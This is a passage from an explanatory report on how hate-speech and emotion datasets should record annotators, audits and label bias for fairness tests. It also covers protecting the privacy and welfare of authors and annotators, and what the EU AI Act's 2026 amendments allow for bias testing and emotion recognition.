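| Annotators | To judge whose reading the labels reflect | 24 people from a recruitment site, 5 of them AAE speakers. Age, gender, race and views on racism and offensive speech, in broad categories |
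| Instructions | To tell a mistake from a different rule | Full text and examples. Quoting a slur to report abuse is harmless |
| Individual ratings | To try other ways of combining them | Five per post, with a code for each annotator |
| Aggregation rule | To reproduce the labels | Majority of five |
| Agreement by group | To find texts that annotators struggle with | Kappa of 0.49 for AAE speakers' posts and 0.68 for others' |
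| Audit sample | To estimate label bias | Three AAE speakers applied the same rule to random posts labelled hateful. They judged 32 of all 80 by AAE speakers harmless, and 8 of 80 by others (out of 160). They found no hate in 100 posts labelled harmless from each group. New labels released for every post |
| Limits on fairness claims | To prevent misuse | Don't compare dialects using the majority labels alone. The 1,000 searched posts can't show how often a classifier misses hate that avoids the listed terms, so use the random posts for that |

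The record covers annotators' views on racism and offensive speech because these were associated with how Americans rated anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' studies. If a language model wrote any of the labels, the record should also give the exact model and version, the prompts, the settings and how the team checked the results, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend.

A tester could use the audit sample as follows. Suppose a classifier flags 43 of the 720 random posts by AAE speakers that the annotators labelled harmless, and 152 of the 3,040 such posts by other members. The measured FPRs are 6.0% and 5.0%, a gap of only 1 percentage point.

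According to the audit, annotators had wrongly labelled 32 harmless posts by AAE speakers as hateful, and about 16 by other members. If the creators had released only these totals, the tester could calculate that the true gap is between about 0.2 and 5 points, ignoring sampling error. Where the gap falls in that range depends on how many of the mislabelled posts the classifier flags.

With the new label for each post, the tester can count how many mislabelled posts the classifier flags. If it flags 28 of the 32 mislabelled posts by AAE speakers and 7 of the 8 that the audit found among other members' posts, the corrected FPRs are about 9.4% and 5.4%. The gap is then 4 points, four times the measured gap. Creators should therefore release the audit label for each post, not just a summary.

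### Measuring bias from the dataset itself

An audit needs new annotators. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes a "data bias profile", a set of measurements that creators can calculate from the data and labels they already have. It compares a historically advantaged group, a, with a disadvantaged group, d, on three measures:

- **Representation difference** is group a's share of the data minus group d's. For the random posts in the invented test set, it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
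- **Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias. Creators train a classifier on the dataset's own labels and compare how well it separates favourable labels from unfavourable ones for each group.
- **Proxy strength** is the AUC of a model that predicts a person's group from the rest of the data.

The formula for the separation difference is

SD = ½ [(AUC_a − AUC_d) + (xAUC(a, d) − xAUC(d, a))].

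AUC_a and AUC_d measure how well the classifier separates the labels within each group. xAUC(a, d) is the probability that the classifier ranks a text from group a with a favourable label above a text from group d with an unfavourable one. In moderation, the favourable label is "harmless". A positive SD means the classifier separates the labels better for the advantaged group.

The researchers tested the measures by adding bias to five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. When they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, the separation difference rose in nearly every dataset, though it barely rose on the COMPAS data. The other two measures stayed fairly stable.

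A profile can also help in choosing a remedy. In a census dataset with strong proxies for marital status, removing the most closely related column greatly reduced the gap between groups, but removing a column made little difference in another dataset with weak proxies. This remedy is hard to apply to text because dialect affects words and grammar throughout a person's writing, so there is no single column to remove.

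The separation difference may also miss the kind of label bias that matters most in text. Random errors make a group's labels harder to predict, so the classifier separates them less well. But if annotators call every post with a certain AAE word hateful, the classifier can learn this rule and separate the group's labels almost perfectly. The first half of the formula would then make the labels look fine, or even biased against the other group. The second half might still detect a problem, because the classifier would score the group's posts as more hateful overall, but the scores would also be higher if the group really did post more hate.

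The paper acknowledges that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from data that reflects a real difference between groups. It also sets no threshold for how much bias is too much and handles only two groups at a time. A profile could help a team decide which datasets to audit first, but it can't replace the audit.

### Whether documentation changes anything

Documentation doesn't correct labels, and critics can cite evidence that asking for more of it achieves little. In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs most of the conferences in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' study, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. Reporting had improved steadily from 2018 to 2021, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial jump when the checklist arrived, and later progress was slower. They can't tell what would have happened without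 the checklist, which may have formalised habits that were already spreading. Even a clear rise in reporting wouldn't have shown that fairness tests had become more accurate.

The people who designed the formats don't claim that forms are enough. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. Bender and Friedman describe data statements as infrastructure that makes it possible to address bias. They also imagine how a strict requirement could backfire, with conferences rejecting papers by newcomers from under-represented regions because the data statements are incomplete, while other researchers reuse old datasets so they can copy the existing statements. Such reuse would be a particular problem for research on abusive language, where three datasets already dominate.

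But specific details have let outsiders find problems. Because Waseem and Hovy's paper listed its query words, Wiegand and colleagues could remove them from the data and measure how much a classifier relied on them. Prabhakaran and colleagues could find the 27 annotators who disagreed with the majority about disgust because the ratings were public. The objection therefore applies much more to general warnings, such as the advice that GoEmotions users "should be aware of these limitations", than to data that a tester can use in a calculation.

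Conferences and websites that host datasets could ask for such data. A template alone won't guarantee that it gets filled in, as the blank section on GoEmotions' Hugging Face page shows, but a conference could require an audit sample before accepting a dataset meant for fairness testing. This can take little extra work. In the invented test set, three people re-read 360 posts, which adds 1,080 judgments to the original 25,000, or about 4%.

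## Protecting the people who wrote, rated or are judged by the data

A tester checking labels for bias wants to know who wrote each post, who rated it and what the raters believe. A stranger could use the same information to find and harass those people. A classifier built on the data can also harm people who neither wrote nor rated any of the posts.

### Authors

If a research paper quotes a post in which a woman reports that a stranger on the bus called her a slur, anyone who pastes the sentence into a search engine may find her account, even if the researchers removed her name. Being found can be dangerous. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, recall that the game developer Zoe Quinn had to leave home during the GamerGate harassment campaign after someone posted Quinn's address on Twitter.

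Researchers can avoid exposing the person who wrote a post by rewording it in their paper until a search for the text no longer finds the original, and telling readers that they have done so. The test set still needs the exact words, because a classifier may react to any of them.

Researchers rarely ask people for permission to use their public posts. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) recommends a more thorough consent process for more private data. Researchers should also follow the platform's terms, remove identifying details and let people withdraw their posts. The option to withdraw is of little use to people who don't know their posts are in a dataset, so a team that can't contact them should at least publish a way to check.

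Consent is practical for emotion data, as Li and colleagues showed when they recruited people to submit and label their own posts. It is less practical for hate speech because people who post hate are unlikely to volunteer it, and testers need those posts to measure how much hate a classifier misses. A reasonable compromise is to ask for consent whenever the team wants something the person who wrote a post didn't publish, such as their race or what they felt, and to restrict access to posts collected without consent.

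Deleted posts are a harder problem. Some teams publish only the posts' ID numbers, so later users have to download the texts from the platform and can't get any that have disappeared. This respects an author's decision to delete a post, but it can distort a fairness test. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 of group A's 1,000 harmless posts and 50 of group B's, a gap of 5 percentage points. If half of the flagged posts disappear, perhaps because the platform removes posts with a similar classifier, the next tester will find false positive rates (FPRs) of 5.3% and 2.6%, so the gap will have almost halved even though the classifier is the same. A team should therefore publish how many posts have disappeared from each group, and how many of those had each label.

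Limiting the number of posts per author protects privacy, because a long series of posts reveals more about a person than one or two. Mohammad mentions a study of loneliness that kept at most three tweets per person. Such a limit would also keep a few prolific accounts from dominating a dataset, as they did in Waseem and Hovy's.

Tests for bias against speakers of African American English (AAE) often estimate an author's dialect or race from their words. Mohammad warns that inferring race or gender this way can misgender people, reinforce the idea that social categories are innate, and help anyone who wants to target a group. Grouping texts by their linguistic features instead may be better. Dorn and colleagues, for example, scored tweets for AAE features, so their results apply to tweets with many such features, whoever wrote them.

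Publishing a dialect score for each post adds little risk if anyone could calculate it with the same public model. Averaging the scores for each account and publishing a guess at the owner's race is much riskier, because it produces a list of people sorted by race. The release should state whether authors reported their own group or the team inferred it, whether the authors consented, and how they can have a post removed.

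### Annotators

People who label hate speech have to read a lot of it. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite reports of high rates of burnout, depression and post-traumatic stress among content moderators. Most annotators work for shorter periods, so their risk is probably lower, but a single post can still upset someone it describes.

Mohammad recommends warning annotators, limiting how much each person reads and offering psychological help where needed. A research ethics board should review the plan before work starts if the texts could affect annotators' well-being.

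Using in-group annotators can concentrate the harm on the people the posts attack. Suppose a test set contains 500 attacks on Muslims and the team wants five Muslim annotators to read each one. If it can recruit only ten, each will read 250 attacks on their own religion. Checking a random sample of 100 attacks instead would reduce this to 50 each and still give a rough estimate of how often the original labels were wrong.

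Annotators should be able to stop at any time and still get paid for the work they have done. Departures can affect the labels, because the people most hurt by a kind of post may be the first to leave. If 40 of 100 annotators would call such posts hateful and 20 of those 40 quit, the share among those who remain falls from 40% to 25%. The team can address this without making it harder to leave by recruiting replacements from the same groups and reporting how many people left and when.

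Pay per item is hard to judge without knowing how long the work took. Lerner and colleagues spent 20 cents per pair of comments. At that rate, someone who takes 30 seconds per pair earns $24 an hour, while someone who takes two minutes earns $6. Hourly pay avoids penalising people who read carefully or need a break after a disturbing post. Mohammad says debates about crowd work focus mostly on pay and give less attention to workers' well-being and rights.

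A dataset release should state the annotators' typical hourly pay, the limit on how much each of them read, the warnings and support they received, and the rules for stopping.

### How few annotators share a combination of traits

Publishing individual ratings with annotators' backgrounds can identify people even without names. Suppose a dataset lists the gender, race, age group and politics of each of its 200 annotators. The table shows how quickly the number of matching people falls as each trait is added, assuming for simplicity that the traits are independent.

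| Trait added to the description | Share of annotators with the trait | Expected number who match so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 |
| Woman | 50% | 100 |
| Black | 12% | 12 |
| Aged 55 or older | 20% | 2.4 |
| Conservative | 15% | 0.36 |

If a Black conservative woman over 55 took part, there is about a 70% chance that nobody else in the data matches her description. If nobody does, a colleague who knows she worked on the project could find her row and read all her ratings, as well as her answers to a questionnaire about racism if the release includes them.

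Broader categories make her harder to identify. If the team removes politics and uses two age groups of equal size, about six people will match her description. But if all six gave the same answer about racism, the colleague still learns her answer.

Tables of averages can also reveal individual answers. Suppose six Black women give scores on a scale from 1 to 5. One table shows an average of 2.0 for all six, and another shows an average of 1.4 for the five who are under 55. The six scores add up to 12 and the five scores add up to 7, so the oldest woman's score must be 5. A team has to check all its tables together, including any it publishes later.

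### Keeping the ratings useful for fairness tests

These precautions make label bias harder to find. Mohammad recommends releasing the individual ratings but describing annotators' demographics only in aggregate. A tester could then see that annotators disagreed about a post in AAE, but not whether AAE speakers rated it differently from everyone else.

The same ethics sheet also suggests publishing a separate label for each important group of annotators, which partly resolves this conflict. A post could have one label from the majority of AAE speakers who read it and another from the majority of other annotators. A tester could calculate the FPR gap with either set of labels without knowing how any one person voted. This requires at least three annotators from each group per post, because if a group had only one, its label would reveal that person's rating.

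The team can also publish only the trait that matters most for the test. For dialect bias, whether an annotator speaks AAE is more useful than their age or income. If only five of 24 annotators speak AAE, also publishing gender and two age groups would split those five into four categories averaging 1.25 people each. In a small project, even publishing a single trait may not protect annotators enough.

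Researchers need the full data to answer some questions, such as whether annotators with certain beliefs about racism caused a gap. The team can keep the data on a secure server and let approved researchers analyse it there. Mohammad mentions a 2021 competition on language and mental health whose organisers kept the data in such a "secure enclave". For many fairness tests, a tester only needs to submit a classifier's decisions and get back the error rates for each group, although the server must limit repeated requests that could isolate one person's ratings.

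The team should tell annotators before they start which of their answers it will publish and which it will restrict. When it releases the data, it should describe the public and restricted versions and report the size of the smallest group of people who share the same combination of published traits.

### People whom the classifier judges

A company could train a classifier on strangers' judgments of the emotions in Reddit comments and sell it as a way to find unhappy employees. Mohammad argues nobody has shown that a person's language reveals even a substantial part of their emotional state. At best, a classifier can estimate what someone is trying to convey or what readers perceive, and these estimates are often wrong.

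A release note should therefore state exactly what the labels describe. For the post "Third weekend in a row with just me and the dog", an accurate description might be "two of three readers perceived contentment". Shortening this to "the author is content" turns two readers' impressions into a claim about how a lonely man feels. If the man labelled the post himself, the note should include that too, but his label for one post doesn't show that a classifier can detect loneliness in someone else's.

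Mohammad considers it riskier to judge individuals than to study trends across many people, because a system usually has little data about any one person and relies on patterns in other people's writing. Mohammad also calls for attention to group privacy, since a profile can harm members of a group without identifying any of them. Dorn and colleagues' emotion maps of Los Angeles identified nobody, but city officials who trusted them might still treat residents of Black neighbourhoods as angrier than they are.

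The ethics sheet also lists uses that it considers inappropriate, including raising someone's insurance premium because of a mental health condition inferred from their posts, finding critics of a government in order to persecute them, and advertising to people when they are emotionally vulnerable. It adds that people should not use emotion recognition for fully automated decisions. Based on these points, the release note for an emotion or hate speech dataset could include the following rules:

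- Don't present a classifier's output as what a person feels.
- Don't use the data to make decisions about a person's job, education, insurance or treatment by the police.
- Don't use it to target advertising at people in distress or to find political opponents.
- Don't try to identify authors or annotators, or to guess the race, gender or religion of individual account holders.
- You may compare error rates between groups, provided you publish only group results.

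The last rule matters because a complete ban on using demographic information would also prevent fairness tests. A ban on all health uses could also be too broad. Mohammad accepts that emotion recognition can assist clinicians who also have other evidence and make the decisions themselves. People affected by a classifier also need to know that it is in use and how to challenge the result.

### What the EU AI Act allows for bias testing

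The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. Developers of these systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The Act's rules on data, in *Article 10* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), also cover where the data came from, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and how the developers prepared the data.

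*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list, so most hate speech classifiers will not have to meet these requirements.

A new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, matters more for these classifiers. It lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as race, religion or political opinions, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The new article does not require testing for systems that are not high-risk.

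The permission applies only if the team can show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. The team must also replace names with codes or otherwise disguise identities, control and record access, and document why it needed the data. It may not give other parties access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the planned storage period ends, whichever comes first.

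These conditions protect authors and annotators but make it harder for outsiders to repeat a test. A team that relies on Article 4a can't publish a file of annotators' races and political views, or share it with an independent auditor, without another legal basis such as the annotators' explicit consent. The team can still publish group results that don't reveal individual answers, and labels that contain no personal data.

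Many academic projects fall outside the AI Act. It exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, as well as most testing before a product goes on sale, according to the marked-up text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) from the law firm Osborne Clarke. EU data protection law still applies to the personal data in those projects.

### Whether the ban on emotion recognition covers text

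Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The 2026 amendments didn't change this ban or its starting date. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban also covers recruitment and admissions. It adds that lawmakers worried that such systems were unreliable, and were also concerned about the power that employers and schools have over people.

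The ban probably doesn't cover a system that analyses only the words of an employee's messages. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban itself doesn't use the defined term and refers more broadly to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person". But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to biometric data and exclude systems that infer emotions from written text.

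Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the guidelines treat keystroke patterns as biometric data. An employer may therefore be banned from inferring anger from how hard or fast someone types, but not from the words they type. This distinction seems hard to justify if the aim is to protect workers from unreliable judgments about their feelings, since text classifiers also make mistakes and the employer has the same power over the worker either way.

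The European Commission says the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. Even if the ban doesn't cover a text classifier, other rules may. For example, a classifier that evaluates job applicants can count as high-risk because of its role in recruitment. Dataset creators who want to rule out emotion detection at work should therefore say explicitly that this includes detection from text.

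### Enforcing restrictions on use

A restriction on a public dataset is hard to enforce. Anyone can download the file, often anonymously, and copy it to another site without the release note. People can seldom tell from a classifier which data it was trained on, so the dataset's creators may never learn of a violation. They may also have weak grounds for a lawsuit, because they usually don't own the copyright in other people's posts.

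A licence restriction can influence companies and universities that want to follow the rules, and it prevents them from claiming they weren't warned. But it gives little protection against a government trying to identify its critics or someone who wants to harass an author. Information that could seriously harm someone should not be in a public file, even if the licence restricts its use.

A signed agreement is stronger because the creators know who has the data and what each user promised. They can require users to delete withdrawn posts and refuse access to anyone who breaks the terms, but they can't make sure every copy is gone. A secure server reduces this risk because users never receive a copy, although they may still misuse what they learn from the results.

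Data protection law applies even to companies that never agreed to a licence. In 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, without explicitly classifying them as biometric. An employee's messages can also be personal data, so a similar complaint about text might succeed even though the AI Act's ban probably doesn't cover text.

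Under controlled access, a company that owns both a classifier and its test set could turn away the researchers most likely to find a problem. An independent host, such as a university archive, could instead approve requests under published criteria and let outside testers run their analyses on its server.
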